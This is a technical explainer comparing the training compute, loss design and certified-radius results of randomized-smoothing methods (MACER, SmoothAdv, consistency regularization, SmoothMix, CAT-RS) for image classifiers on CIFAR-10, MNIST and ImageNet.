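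Comparing the networks also takes compute. Certifying one network on the full test set takes as much compute as 44 Gaussian runs, so certifying all 320 networks in the complete PGD grid would take about 14,000 runs' worth, more than twice the compute needed to train them. Certifying only a few hundred images per network can save most of this compute, but it makes the comparison noisier.

The settings found this way may not suit another network. Jeong and Shin took the best settings for ResNet-110 at σ = 0.50 (m = 2, ε = 2.0) and applied them to two other architectures, ResNet-20 and DenseNet-40. They compared the results with those of the standard configuration (m = 8, ε = 1.0), which nobody had tuned for these networks either:

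| Network | ACR, standard settings | ACR, best settings for ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.689 | 0.717 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.692 | 0.682 |
| DenseNet-40 | 0.671 | 0.659 |

On ResNet-20, the settings tuned for ResNet-110 lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 63% to 51% and raised it at radius 1.75 from 15% to 23%. The gain at large radii did not make up for the loss at small ones. Jeong and Shin conclude that SmoothAdv may need further tuning on these architectures, which would mean repeating at least part of the search.

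## What does maximizing the certified radius directly save?

MACER, short for MAximizing the CErtified Radius, avoids the attack, which takes 87% of SmoothAdv's compute when it has ten steps. The certified radius has a formula, so MACER puts the radius into the loss and enlarges it by gradient descent. But estimating the radius takes many noisy copies of each image, and the CIFAR-10 schedule is about three times as long as usual. Counted in network passes, a full MACER run on CIFAR-10 takes as much compute as 47 Gaussian augmentation runs. SmoothAdv takes as much as 61 runs with eight noise samples and ten attack steps, but only 15 with two samples.

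### Two ways to fail

Suppose the aim is a certified radius of at least ε. The smoothed classifier can fail on an image in two ways: by returning the wrong class, or by returning the right class with too small a radius. Its error at radius ε, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, is therefore a sum:

error = 1[g(x) ≠ y] + 1[g(x) = y and R(x) < ε]

Neither term has a useful gradient, because each jumps between 0 and 1. *MACER* replaces each one with a quantity that has a gradient and is at least as large, up to a constant factor, so that lowering the replacement also lowers a bound on the error. For the first term it uses the cross-entropy loss. For the second, which applies only to correctly classified images, it uses a hinge:

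λ · max{ε + ε̃ − R(x), 0}

Here ε̃ is a small safety margin and λ scales the term. If the radius is below ε, the bracket is larger than ε̃, so the product is larger than 1 whenever λ is at least 1/ε̃. Once the radius reaches ε + ε̃, the hinge is zero and no longer affects the classifier's weights.

### The soft smoothed classifier

The radius in the hinge depends on votes, which provide no useful gradient. MACER therefore replaces the votes with average class probabilities, as SmoothAdv's attack does, and its developers call the result the soft smoothed classifier. Let p̄_y be the average probability of the true class over the m noisy copies and p̄_r that of the runner-up. The soft radius is

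R_soft = (σ/2) · ξ, where ξ = Φ⁻¹(p̄_y) − Φ⁻¹(p̄_r)

If the averages are exact, this is a valid guarantee for the soft smoothed classifier. Moving the image a distance d lowers the first term of ξ by at most d/σ and raises the second by at most the same amount, so the gap between them can't close before d reaches σξ/2.

The inverse temperature β controls how closely the soft version follows the votes. The program multiplies the network's raw scores (logits) by β before turning them into probabilities. If the true class's logit is 0.2 higher than that of its only rival, the true class gets a probability of 0.55 at β = 1 and 0.96 at β = 16. As β grows, the probabilities approach 0 or 1 and the soft radius approaches the ordinary one.

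MACER's developers use the soft version only for training and certify with hard votes, which gave larger radii in all their comparisons. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes a trade-off between hard votes, which give the largest margin between classes, and soft outputs, which vary less from one noise sample to the next. Its certification procedure picks a temperature for each input.

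### Why the loss needs a hinge

Maximizing the soft radius without a limit would make training unstable, because Φ⁻¹ becomes very steep as the probability approaches 1. Its slope is 2.5 at 0.5, 38 at 0.99 and about 2,500 at 0.9999.

The hinge switches the radius term off before the slope grows without limit. In the final loss, a single setting γ = 2(ε + ε̃)/σ takes the place of the target radius and the margin:

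L = −log p̄_y + (λσ/2) · max{γ − ξ, 0} · 1[the soft smoothed classifier is correct]

The developers use γ = 8 throughout. At that value, the radius term acts only while p̄_y is below 0.99997. The slope for the true class at that threshold is about 7,500, which is still steep but finite.

γ = 8 also corresponds to a radius of 4σ, just above the 3.81σ that certification can report with 100,000 samples. A larger γ would therefore reward radii that nobody can certify, and the developers' tests fit this. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, raising γ from 2 to 8 increased the ACR from 0.455 to 0.556, and every larger value gave between 0.534 and 0.543.

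An example shows how much the second term changes training. Take σ = 0.25, λ = 12 and an image with average probabilities of 0.9 for the true class and 0.1 for the runner-up. The soft radius is 0.32. The cross-entropy is only 0.11, so ordinary training would barely change the network for this image. The radius term is 8.2, so MACER keeps enlarging the radius. (For simplicity, the example uses the same β in both terms. In practice the developers found training more stable when they applied the large β only to the radius term.)

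### One training step

For each batch of images, the program does the following:

1. It draws m noise samples for each image, runs all the noisy copies through the network, and averages the class probabilities for each image.
2. It picks out the images whose true class has the highest average probability.
3. For those images, it finds the runner-up class and computes ξ.
4. It adds the cross-entropy of all the images to the radius terms of the correctly classified ones, runs one backward pass, and updates the weights.

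Steps 2 and 3 take almost no compute because they only involve short lists of probabilities. MACER takes 3m units per image, or 48 with the 16 noise samples it uses on CIFAR-10. SmoothAdv takes 184 units with eight samples and ten attack steps, or 46 with two samples and the same number of steps. MACER's peak memory is high partly because both terms of its loss depend on the average prediction.

### The saving depends on the rival

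MACER's developers trained for 440 epochs on CIFAR-10 instead of the standard 150, and for 120 epochs on ImageNet instead of 90. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023) combine MACER's loss with an attack in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, and cite the threefold increase in epochs as a drawback of MACER. The table gives the resulting multiples.

| Dataset | Method | m | T | Cost multiple | Epochs | Whole-run multiple |
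|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MACER | 16 | 0 | 16 | 440 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10 | MACER, short schedule | 16 | 0 | 16 | 150 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 8 | 10 | 61 | 150 | 61 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 4 | 10 | 31 | 150 | 31 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 2 | 10 | 15 | 150 | 15 |
| ImageNet | MACER | 2 | 0 | 2 | 120 | 2.7 |
| ImageNet | SmoothAdv | 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 90 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | SmoothAdv | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 90 | 1.7 |

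At each noise level, *MACER* compares its method with the SmoothAdv network that has the highest ACR among those Salman and colleagues released. At σ = 0.25, that network was trained with eight noise samples, and MACER needs 23% less compute. At σ = 0.50 and 1.00, the best network used only two samples, and MACER needs three times as much compute. Even if SmoothAdv's code also computed weight gradients during the attack, the two-sample version would take only as much compute as 22 Gaussian runs. The choice of network isn't clear-cut at σ = 0.25 either, since Jeong and Shin chose a four-sample network from the same release, which takes about a third less compute than MACER.

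The short schedule compares better. At σ = 0.25, MACER with 150 epochs reached an ACR of 0.531, against 0.538 for SmoothAdv with eight samples, using about a quarter of the compute. This agrees with the developers' claim, based on measured hours, that the short version is four times faster. At σ = 0.50, the two methods used nearly the same compute (16 and 15 Gaussian runs) and had nearly the same ACR (0.712 and 0.709). Training for the full 440 epochs raised MACER's ACR to 0.556 at σ = 0.25 and 0.726 at σ = 0.50, a small gain for tripling the compute. All these scores come from 500 test images, and Jeong and Shin measured lower ones for the 440-epoch networks on the full test set.

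On ImageNet, MACER takes slightly more compute than SmoothAdv by this count, although its reported training time was shorter. Neither method takes much more compute than Gaussian augmentation there, because both use at most two noise samples. With two samples, MACER reached an ACR of 0.544 at σ = 0.25 and 0.831 at σ = 0.50, compared with 0.528 and 0.815 for SmoothAdv and 0.470 and 0.720 for Gaussian augmentation.

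*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) estimates that MACER can increase the ACR by 10–20% but multiplies the training cost by more than ten. The developers' results on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, fit that estimate at σ = 0.25. The ACR rose by 15%, and training used the same 16 samples and 440 epochs as on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the ACR gain of 15–17% was also in the estimated range, but training took only 2.7 times the compute. On CIFAR-10, training took more than ten times the compute, as estimated (47 times), but the ACR gain was above the range, at 34% for σ = 0.25 and more at the higher noise levels.

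Researchers have since used the hinge outside image classification. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) adds it to reinforcement learning for agents that must find routes while an attacker tampers with their observations. The paper uses the hinge instead of SmoothAdv partly because it requires less computation. According to the paper, the hinge adds one forward pass per batch, whereas SmoothAdv would roughly double the training computation. That figure leaves out the backward pass that the hinge also needs.

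### How many samples does it need?

The number of noise samples determines most of MACER's cost, so it matters how far that number can be reduced. The developers trained CIFAR-10 networks with 1 to 16 samples, keeping λ at 12. The multiples below assume the full 440 epochs.

| Noise samples m | Whole-run multiple | ACR, σ = 0.25 | ACR, σ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.448 | 0.306 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 0.519 | 0.589 |
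| 4 | 11.7 | 0.517 | 0.665 |
| 8 | 23.5 | 0.538 | 0.699 |
| 16 | 46.9 | 0.556 | 0.712 |

At σ = 0.50, going from one sample to two nearly doubles the ACR, while going from 8 to 16 adds only 0.013 and doubles the compute. At σ = 0.25, the gains are smaller and less regular.

Extra samples might help simply because the network sees more noisy images at each step, whatever the loss. The developers also trained networks with 16 samples and λ = 0, which removes the radius term. Together with Gaussian augmentation, which has one sample and no radius term, these runs make it possible to separate the two effects:

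| Noise level and samples | ACR without the radius term (λ = 0) | ACR with it (λ = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25, m = 1 | 0.416 | 0.448 |
| σ = 0.25, m = 16 | 0.488 | 0.556 |
| σ = 0.50, m = 1 | 0.491 | 0.306 |
| σ = 0.50, m = 16 | 0.515 | 0.712 |

At σ = 0.50, only the combination of 16 samples and the radius term works. Using 16 samples without the radius term is barely better than Gaussian augmentation, and using the radius term with a single sample is much worse. A likely reason is that one noisy copy gives almost no information about how often the network is right under noise. With β = 16, the network's probability for that copy is usually close to 0 or 1, so the estimated radius is either very large or missing. At σ = 0.25, the samples and the radius term each help on their own, and the samples help more.

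Longer training may account for part of the gain from extra samples, because the Gaussian networks trained for 150 epochs instead of 440. The losses also differed, because Gaussian training averaged the loss over the noise, whereas MACER with λ = 0 averages the probabilities and then takes the logarithm.

The sample test at σ = 0.50 probably overstates how many samples MACER needs, because it used λ = 12 when the best value there was 4. A strong radius term hurts most when the radius estimate is poor, as the single-sample result shows. The ImageNet networks were trained with two samples and λ between 3 and 6, which also suggests that a weaker radius term can work with fewer samples. Nobody has published a CIFAR-10 test with λ tuned separately for each number of samples.

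### Maximizing the radius without sampling

Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh (2021), in *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances*, removed the noise samples altogether. Their program treats the noise inside the network as Gaussian and calculates its mean and covariance layer by layer. At the last layer it has the mean score μ of each class and the variance of the difference between the top two scores. The radius follows directly:

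R = σ(μ_y − μ_r)/s

where s is the standard deviation of that difference. Φ⁻¹ cancels out of the formula, and its steep slope with it.

Zhen and colleagues report training five times as fast as MACER on CIFAR-10, but only 1.5 times as fast on ImageNet, where MACER uses two samples. On ImageNet, their method's ACR was slightly higher than MACER's at all three noise levels. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, it was 0.543, compared with 0.726 for MACER and 0.491 for Gaussian augmentation, so their method lost most of MACER's gain. The architecture may explain part of the gap with MACER, since Zhen and colleagues used an 18-layer network and their figures for MACER are identical to those published for ResNet-110.

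The method also has trouble with deep networks. To keep the calculation manageable, it uses an upper bound on the covariance, which gets looser at each layer. In an 18-layer network on ImageNet, the bound exceeded the value measured with 1,000 noise samples by 5% at the first layer and by 70% at the seventeenth. Zhen and colleagues list very deep networks and heavy noise as limitations. They also had to leave out batch normalization and max pooling.

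### Tuning

MACER has four settings of its own: m, λ, γ and β. Its developers kept γ at 8 and β at 16 on every dataset, but changed λ with the dataset and the noise level. On CIFAR-10 they used λ = 12 at σ = 0.25 and λ = 4 at σ = 0.50. At σ = 1.00 they started with λ = 0 and switched to 12 after the learning rate dropped. On ImageNet they used λ = 6 at the lowest noise level and λ = 3 at the other two. Jeong and Shin had to reduce λ from the published value of 16 to 6 when they trained MACER on MNIST at σ = 1.00, because training failed at 16.

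λ also sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. At σ = 0.50 on CIFAR-10, raising it from 0 to 16 lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 69% to 60% and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 6% to 21%. The ACR is less sensitive, staying between 0.700 and 0.726 for every tested value from 2 to 16, so a rough search may be enough.

Each trial, however, requires a full training run. The developers' tests of the four settings cover 48 different CIFAR-10 networks at two noise levels. If all of them trained for 440 epochs, they took about as much compute as 2,000 Gaussian runs, comparable to the roughly 2,600 for Salman and colleagues' published PGD results.

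The settings seem to carry over to other architectures. Jeong and Shin used the values tuned for ResNet-110 at σ = 0.50 and got an ACR of 0.661 on ResNet-20 and 0.641 on DenseNet-40, compared with 0.524 and 0.494 for Gaussian augmentation. SmoothAdv in its standard configuration was still about 0.03 higher than theirs on both.

### The objection to soft probabilities

Jeong and Shin object to replacing votes with probabilities in both MACER and SmoothAdv. A vote depends only on which class comes first, so a base classifier can reach the largest possible radius without being confident. Suppose it gives the true class a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy, and the only rival 0.4. The true class wins every vote, and the certified radius is 3.81σ. The soft radius at β = 1 is only 0.25σ, so training would keep changing a classifier that is already as robust as certification can show. Jeong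 and Shin argue that the approximation rules out many good solutions in this way.

A large β removes much of this problem. At β = 16, the same classifier has a soft radius of 2.96σ, and a probability of 0.66 on every copy would be enough to switch the hinge off. The developers' tests of β give an idea of how much the approximation reduces the ACR. Going from β = 1 to the best value raised the ACR from 0.513 to 0.556 at σ = 0.25 and from 0.696 to 0.719 at σ = 0.50. But too large a β lowers the ACR, which fell to 0.517 and 0.579, respectively, at β = 64.

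Jeong and Shin also object that MACER can drive the logits to arbitrarily large values, because it maximizes the gap between the top two classes. They tested 10,000 noisy copies of one MNIST image, and the MACER network's outputs varied over a much wider range than those of a network trained with their own method. This is weak evidence because it comes from one image, and the hinge limits how large a gap the radius term rewards. But the limit applies to the average over the noisy copies. If one copy in 16 falls firmly in the wrong class, the average probability of the correct class can't exceed 0.94, and the radius term stays active however confident the network is on the other 15.

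## Why can consistency regularization manage with two noise samples?

Jeong and Shin's consistency regularization adds a penalty that only compares the network's predictions on noisy copies of an image, and two copies are enough for that. The method needs neither an attack nor an estimate of the certified radius, so training takes only about twice as much compute as Gaussian augmentation.

### From the robust error to a penalty

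Jeong and Shin divide the error into the same two parts as MACER: wrong answers, and right answers with a radius below ε. They use ordinary training on noisy images for the first part and look for a simple condition under which the second part is zero.

Counting every image with a small radius, whether or not the class is right, can only make the second part larger:

1[g(x) = y and R(x) < ε] ≤ 1[R(x) < ε] = 1[p_A < Φ(ε/σ)]

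The last step uses R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and ε = 1, the threshold Φ(2) is 0.977, so an image counts as a failure if fewer than 97.7% of its noisy copies get the same class. If the network gives the same prediction on every noisy copy, p_A is 1 and the error is zero for any ε.

The true label has dropped out of the right-hand side, so the penalty is only useful alongside a loss that rewards correct answers.

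The certificate also doesn't require identical predictions, only matching votes. If one copy gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, both vote for that class, but the penalty still pushes their probabilities closer together. A NeurIPS reviewer of Jeong and Shin's paper pointed out that two networks can therefore have the same p_A but different losses. The paper's justification is that, for a given image, any network that minimizes the penalty also minimizes disagreement between the votes. That is true at the minimum, but partly reducing the penalty doesn't necessarily enlarge the radius.

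### The loss

Write pᵢ for the network's class probabilities on copy i and p̄ for their average over the m copies. The penalty is based on the cross-entropy between the average and each prediction, which splits into two terms:

cross-entropy(p̄, pᵢ) = KL(p̄‖pᵢ) + H(p̄)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far pᵢ is from the average, and is zero only if the two are equal. The entropy H(p̄) measures how spread out the average is across the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely.

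In an earlier preprint, Jeong and Shin multiplied the whole cross-entropy by a single weight λ. The Jeong and Shin paper as published gives each term its own weight:

L = (1/m) Σ [ℓ(pᵢ, y) + λ KL(p̄‖pᵢ)] + η H(p̄)

Here ℓ(pᵢ, y) is the ordinary cross-entropy loss against the true label, as in Gaussian augmentation. The weight η is 0.5 in nearly all the experiments, and setting λ = η recovers the plain cross-entropy.

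The following example has two classes, two noisy copies, λ = 10 and η = 0.5. Both pairs of predictions have the same average.

| | Pair that agrees | Pair that disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class on each copy | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.95 and 0.45 |
| Loss against the true label | 0.357 | 0.425 |
| λ × average KL divergence | 0 | 2.256 |
| η × entropy of the average | 0.305 | 0.305 |
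| Total | 0.662 | 2.986 |

In the second pair, the classifier predicts the wrong class for one of the copies. This barely changes the loss against the true label, because the very confident prediction on the other copy offsets most of the increase. The KL term makes the total more than four times as large.

Consistency regularization needs at least two noisy copies. With m = 1, the average is the prediction itself, so the KL divergence is zero for any weights and has no gradient. Only the entropy term remains, which rewards a confident prediction on that one copy and contains no information about any other.

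Consistency regularization uses no attack, so it has no inner loop of backward passes. Only the number of noisy copies multiplies the compute per training step, and using two copies doubles it. The training schedules are standard, so compute for the whole run also doubles. The measured training time on CIFAR-10 was 1.9 times that of Gaussian augmentation.

### Do more samples help?

Jeong and Shin trained networks on MNIST with two, four and eight noise samples. The table gives the ACR, with Gaussian augmentation in the first row.

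| Noise samples m | Cost multiple | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Gaussian augmentation) | 1 | 0.911 | 1.553 | 1.620 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.926 | 1.657 | 1.740 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.928 | 1.666 | 1.756 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.929 | 1.667 | 1.762 |

At σ = 1.00, two samples give about 85% of the gain that eight give. The preprint's version of the loss gave slightly higher scores at that noise level (1.750, 1.762 and 1.771), which also rose little with more samples. The small gains from extra samples are probably real, since five repeated runs with two samples had a standard deviation of only 0.0017, but each doubling of the compute raises the score very little.

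By contrast, going from two samples to eight raised MACER's ACR from 0.589 to 0.699 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50. The two tests are not directly comparable, because MNIST is much easier than CIFAR-10. But consistency regularization also works with two samples on CIFAR-10, where it reached an ACR of 0.720 at σ = 0.50, compared with 0.691 for MACER with 16 samples.

### Why MACER may need more samples

A likely explanation is that sampling errors average out in a consistency penalty but not in an estimate of the radius. This is an inference, and it is easiest to see with a penalty on squared differences. If V is the total variance of the network's predictions under noise, then for two independent noisy copies

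E‖p₁ − p₂‖² = 2V

A single pair gives a crude estimate of V, but the estimate is right on average, so the errors largely cancel over thousands of training steps. If the penalty uses the mean squared distance from the average of m copies, its expected value is (1 − 1/m)V, which is zero for one copy, half of V for two and seven eighths of V for eight. Using few copies only shrinks the expected penalty by a known factor, and a larger λ can compensate. The KL divergence behaves much like a rescaled squared distance when the predictions are close, so roughly the same argument applies.

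Work on other problems supports this for small amounts of noise. *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* (2018) shows that a consistency loss with one random perturbation estimates the squared norm of the network's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the outputs change with each input value. *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) proves that a similar penalty with two random perturbations is right on average and has bounded variance. Randomized smoothing uses much more noise, so these results apply only in part.

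MACER, by contrast, applies Φ⁻¹ to the average probability, and Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Suppose there are two classes and the network is right on 90% of noisy copies, giving the true class a probability of 0.999 when it is right and 0.001 when it is wrong. The soft radius is then 1.28σ. With two copies, the network is right on both 81% of the time, and the estimated radius in those cases is 3.1σ. Overall, the two-copy estimates average about 2.5σ, nearly twice the true value. With 16 copies, they average about 1.6σ. More training steps do not remove this bias, but more copies per step reduce it.

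### Choosing λ and the form of the penalty

The weight λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Jeong and Shin varied it on MNIST at σ = 1.00, and the preprint contains the same test with the earlier loss. Accuracy in this table is certified accuracy at radius 0, in percent.

| λ | ACR, published loss | Accuracy | ACR, preprint loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.619 | 96.3 | 1.620 | 96.4 |
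| 1 | 1.714 | 96.0 | 1.707 | 96.0 |
| 5 | 1.740 | 95.0 | 1.741 | 95.0 |
| 10 | 1.735 | 94.1 | 1.743 | 94.2 |
| 20 | 1.720 | 93.0 | 1.750 | 92.5 |
| 25 | 1.226 | 73.2 | 1.737 | 90.5 |
| 30 | 0.846 | 44.9 | 1.713 | 87.4 |
| 40 | – | – | 0.432 | 11.3 |
| 50 | 0.456 | 15.2 | – | – |

Any λ from 1 to 20 gives most of the benefit with either loss. Beyond that range, training can fail. With the preprint's loss at λ = 40, certified accuracy was 11.3% at every radius tested, and the ACR was 0.432, about 11.3% of the largest certifiable radius at σ = 1.00, which is 3.81. A network that labelled every image "1", the most common digit in the test set, would get the same scores. With the published loss, the decline starts earlier, at λ = 25, and is more gradual.

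Jeong and Shin also tried two simpler penalties, the squared difference between two predictions and the KL divergence without the entropy term. These are the ACRs on MNIST at σ = 1.00:

| Penalty | λ = 5 | λ = 20 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | 1.732 | 1.677 | 1.603 |
| KL divergence only | 1.729 | 1.713 | 1.707 |
| KL divergence and entropy (η = 0.5) | 1.740 | 1.720 | 0.456 |

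All three penalties beat Gaussian augmentation at λ = 5, so the idea doesn't depend on the exact formula. However, a network can satisfy the simpler penalties by giving every class the same probability on every copy, and Jeong and Shin found that a large λ often pushed predictions too far in that direction. The entropy term counteracts this by rewarding a confident average prediction. At λ = 20, the ACR rises with the weight on the entropy, from 1.713 without the term to 1.720 at η = 0.5 and 1.750 in the preprint's loss, where the weight is 20.

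But the entropy term seems to make training less stable at large λ. At λ = 50, the network trained with KL divergence alone had an ACR of 1.707, while the one trained with both terms had nearly collapsed, possibly because both terms are zero when a network confidently gives every image the same class.

The best λ still depends on the dataset and the noise level. On CIFAR-10, Jeong and Shin used 20 at σ = 0.25 and 10 at the two higher noise levels. On ImageNet they used 5, but lowered η to 0.1 at σ = 1.00. For each noise level, searching five values of λ takes as much compute as ten Gaussian runs, compared with 165 runs for the published SmoothAdv settings at one attack radius.

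### Stability training also uses two passes

A similar method with the same cost multiple does much worse on CIFAR-10. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, used stability training, which compares a clean image with one noisy copy:

L = ℓ(F(x), y) + λ · cross-entropy(F(x), F(x + δ))

The network learns the label from the clean image, and the second term pulls its prediction on the noisy copy towards its prediction on the clean one. Li and colleagues describe the extra computation as almost nothing, which is fair compared with adversarial training. But it is double the compute of Gaussian augmentation, because both images need a forward and a backward pass.

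Jeong and Shin tested stability training on CIFAR-10 with five values of λ and got these ACRs:

| Noise level | Gaussian augmentation | Stability, λ = 1 | Stability, λ = 2 | Stability, λ = 5, 10 or 20 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 0.424 | 0.408 | 0.421 | 0.102 | 0.552 |
| σ = 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.496 | 0.521 | 0.206 | 0.720 |
| σ = 1.00 | 0.542 | 0.526 | 0.414 | 0.381 | 0.756 |

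Stability training never beat Gaussian augmentation here. With λ = 5 or more, accuracy fell to 10–11% at every noise level, about the same as guessing. On MNIST, however, stability training did slightly better than Gaussian augmentation, with an ACR of 1.634 against 1.620 at σ = 1.00.

Jeong and Shin argue that stability training requires the network to perform well on both clean and noisy images, which is harder than performing well on noisy images alone. The smoothed classifier runs the network only on noisy images, so training it to perform well on clean ones brings no direct benefit. Consistency regularization compares noisy copies with each other and never uses the clean image.

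Li and colleagues concluded the opposite, that stability training generally works better than Gaussian augmentation. They used a smaller network with seven convolutional layers. Their main text describes the comparison network only as one without stability training, so it may not have been trained on noise.

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) provides stronger evidence that stability training can work on CIFAR-10. It combined stability training with 500,000 additional unlabelled images at σ = 0.25 and beat the best earlier certified accuracy by 10 percentage points. Its own baseline without the additional images was only 5 points below that result. The paper used the KL divergence instead of the cross-entropy, so its penalty did not also reward confident predictions on clean images. That may have made a collapse less likely, but nobody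 has isolated the effect.

### Adding the penalty to SmoothAdv

Consistency regularization can also be combined with SmoothAdv's attack. The program first searches for a perturbed image x̂, then applies the penalty to the predictions on the noisy copies x̂ + δᵢ. SmoothAdv already computes these predictions for its weight update, so the penalty adds no network passes when there are at least two noise samples. The program still has to run the attack, so the combination takes as much compute as SmoothAdv.

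On CIFAR-10, Jeong and Shin added the penalty to the best SmoothAdv settings for each noise level, with λ between 1 and 2. The cost multiples below come from the pass counts for those settings.

| Noise level | Cost multiple with SmoothAdv | ACR, SmoothAdv | ACR, SmoothAdv with consistency | ACR, consistency alone (cost multiple 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 31 | 0.544 | 0.548 | 0.552 |
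| σ = 0.50 | 15 | 0.717 | 0.726 | 0.720 |
| σ = 1.00 | 15 | 0.785 | 0.816 | 0.756 |

At the two lower noise levels, adding the attack to consistency regularization changes the ACR by less than 0.01 and multiplies the compute by about 8 to 15. At σ = 1.00, it raises the ACR by a substantial 0.060 and takes about eight times the compute.

A lighter attack would narrow the difference in compute. The sample MNIST command in Jeong and Shin's released code uses two noise samples and two attack steps, which gives a compute multiple of 4.7. Jeong and Shin report no ImageNet results for the combination. The SmoothAdv networks on ImageNet used one noise sample, so the penalty would need a second, raising the compute multiple from 1.7 to 3.3 with a one-step attack.

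## What do later methods that combine these ideas cost?

Researchers have since combined the attack, the radius term and the comparison between noisy copies in several ways. On CIFAR-10, three of these combinations take about 9 to 19 times as much compute as Gaussian augmentation. A different approach averages several networks, and training them takes as much compute as training each one separately, added together.

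*SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) trains on mixtures of an image and an adversarial version of it. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) proposes CAT-RS, which picks the loss for each image according to how often the network classifies its noisy copies correctly. AdvMacer, from Liu and colleagues, applies MACER's loss to attacked images. All three methods keep the standard schedules of 150 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 90 on ImageNet, so the compute multiple also applies to the whole run, apart from some preparation that CAT-RS needs. The figures in brackets apply if the code also computes weight gradients during the attack.

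| Method | Dataset | m | T | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothMix | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 4 | 9.3 (12) |
| CAT-RS | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 4 | 18.7 (24) |
| AdvMacer, σ = 0.25 and 0.50 | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 2 | 18.7 (24) |
| AdvMacer, σ = 1.00 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 2 | 9.3 (12) |
| SmoothMix | ImageNet | 1 | 1 | 2.7 (3) |
| CAT-RS | ImageNet | 2 | 1 | 5.3 (6) |
| AdvMacer | ImageNet | 1 | 1 | 1.7 (2) |

### SmoothMix

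A strong attack can change an image so much that it no longer clearly shows its original class. Jeong, Park and colleagues found that smoothed classifiers tend to be very confident about such images. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, the leading wrong class got 24% of the votes on an average clean test image and 82% after an attack of length 5. Confident wrong predictions near an image limit the radius that can be certified for it.

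SmoothMix reduces this confidence. It runs SmoothAdv's attack for T steps of length α but never pulls the image back to a fixed distance. It then mixes the original image x with the attacked image x̃, and mixes their targets in the same proportion:

x_mix = (1 − λ)x + λx̃

y_mix = (1 − λ)F̂(x) + λ/C

F̂(x) is the network's average prediction on noisy copies of x, C is the number of classes, and λ is a random number between 0 and ½. The further the mixture is from the original, the closer its target is to equal probabilities for all classes. With ten classes and λ = 0.4, a class with a probability of 0.9 on the original gets a target of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The full loss is

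L = ℓ(F(x + δ), y) + η ℓ(F(x_mix + δ), y_mix)

with η = 5 on CIFAR-10. The first attack step already produces F̂(x), so the target takes no extra passes. But the weight update needs noisy copies of both x and x_mix, which doubles it from 3m to 6m units. Adding 2mT units for the attack gives a cost multiple of m(2 + 2T/3).

An optional variant replaces x with the image the attack produces after one step. This takes no extra passes either. On CIFAR-10, it raised the ACR from 0.715 to 0.737 at σ = 0.50 but lowered it from 0.553 to 0.548 at σ = 0.25.

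Most of the attack steps seem unnecessary. Jeong, Park and colleagues varied their number on MNIST at σ = 1.00, with four noise samples, while keeping the total length of the attack at 8:

| Attack steps T | Step length α | Cost multiple | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10.7 | 1.785 |
| 2 | 4 | 13.3 | 1.788 |
| 4 | 2 | 18.7 | 1.790 |
| 8 | 1 | 29.3 | 1.789 |

One long step performs nearly as well as eight short ones with about a third of the compute, while Gaussian augmentation is far behind, with an ACR of 1.620. The number of samples matters a little more than the number of steps. With eight steps, the ACR was 1.744 for one sample, 1.776 for two, 1.789 for four and 1.788 for eight. If the same held on CIFAR-10, using two samples and one step would reduce the cost multiple from 9.3 to 5.3, but these tests cover only MNIST.

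### CAT-RS

Some noisy copies are so degraded that learning to classify them may do more harm than good. CAT-RS ignores some of these copies and saves the attack for images that the network already classifies reliably. For each image, the program does the following:

1. It runs m noisy copies through the network and finds the share p̂ that the network gets right.
2. It draws a random number K from a binomial distribution with m trials and success probability p̂.
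3. It trains on the K copies with the smallest cross-entropy losses, or on the easiest copy if K is zero. This loss is L_low, the sum of those losses divided by m.
4. If K = m, it adds a second loss, L_high, for the worst noise that an attack can find.

With four copies, an image that the network always gets right always receives the second loss. If the network gets three of the four right, the chance is 0.75⁴, or 32%. In symbols,

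L = L_low + λ · 1[K = m] · L_high

L_high = max KL(F(x + δᵢ*), ŷ), over all i and all δᵢ* within ε of δᵢ

SmoothAdv looks for one perturbation that works on all the noisy copies, whereas CAT-RS changes each noise sample separately and then keeps the worst. Both need the same number of passes, because SmoothAdv also computes a gradient for every copy. The CAT-RS weight update again uses two sets of copies, so its cost multiple follows the same formula as SmoothMix's.

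The published algorithm attacks every image and then discards the result wherever K is below m. The program computes K before the attack starts, so it could skip those images. If K were below m for half the images in a batch, skipping them would reduce the cost multiple from 18.7 to 11.3.

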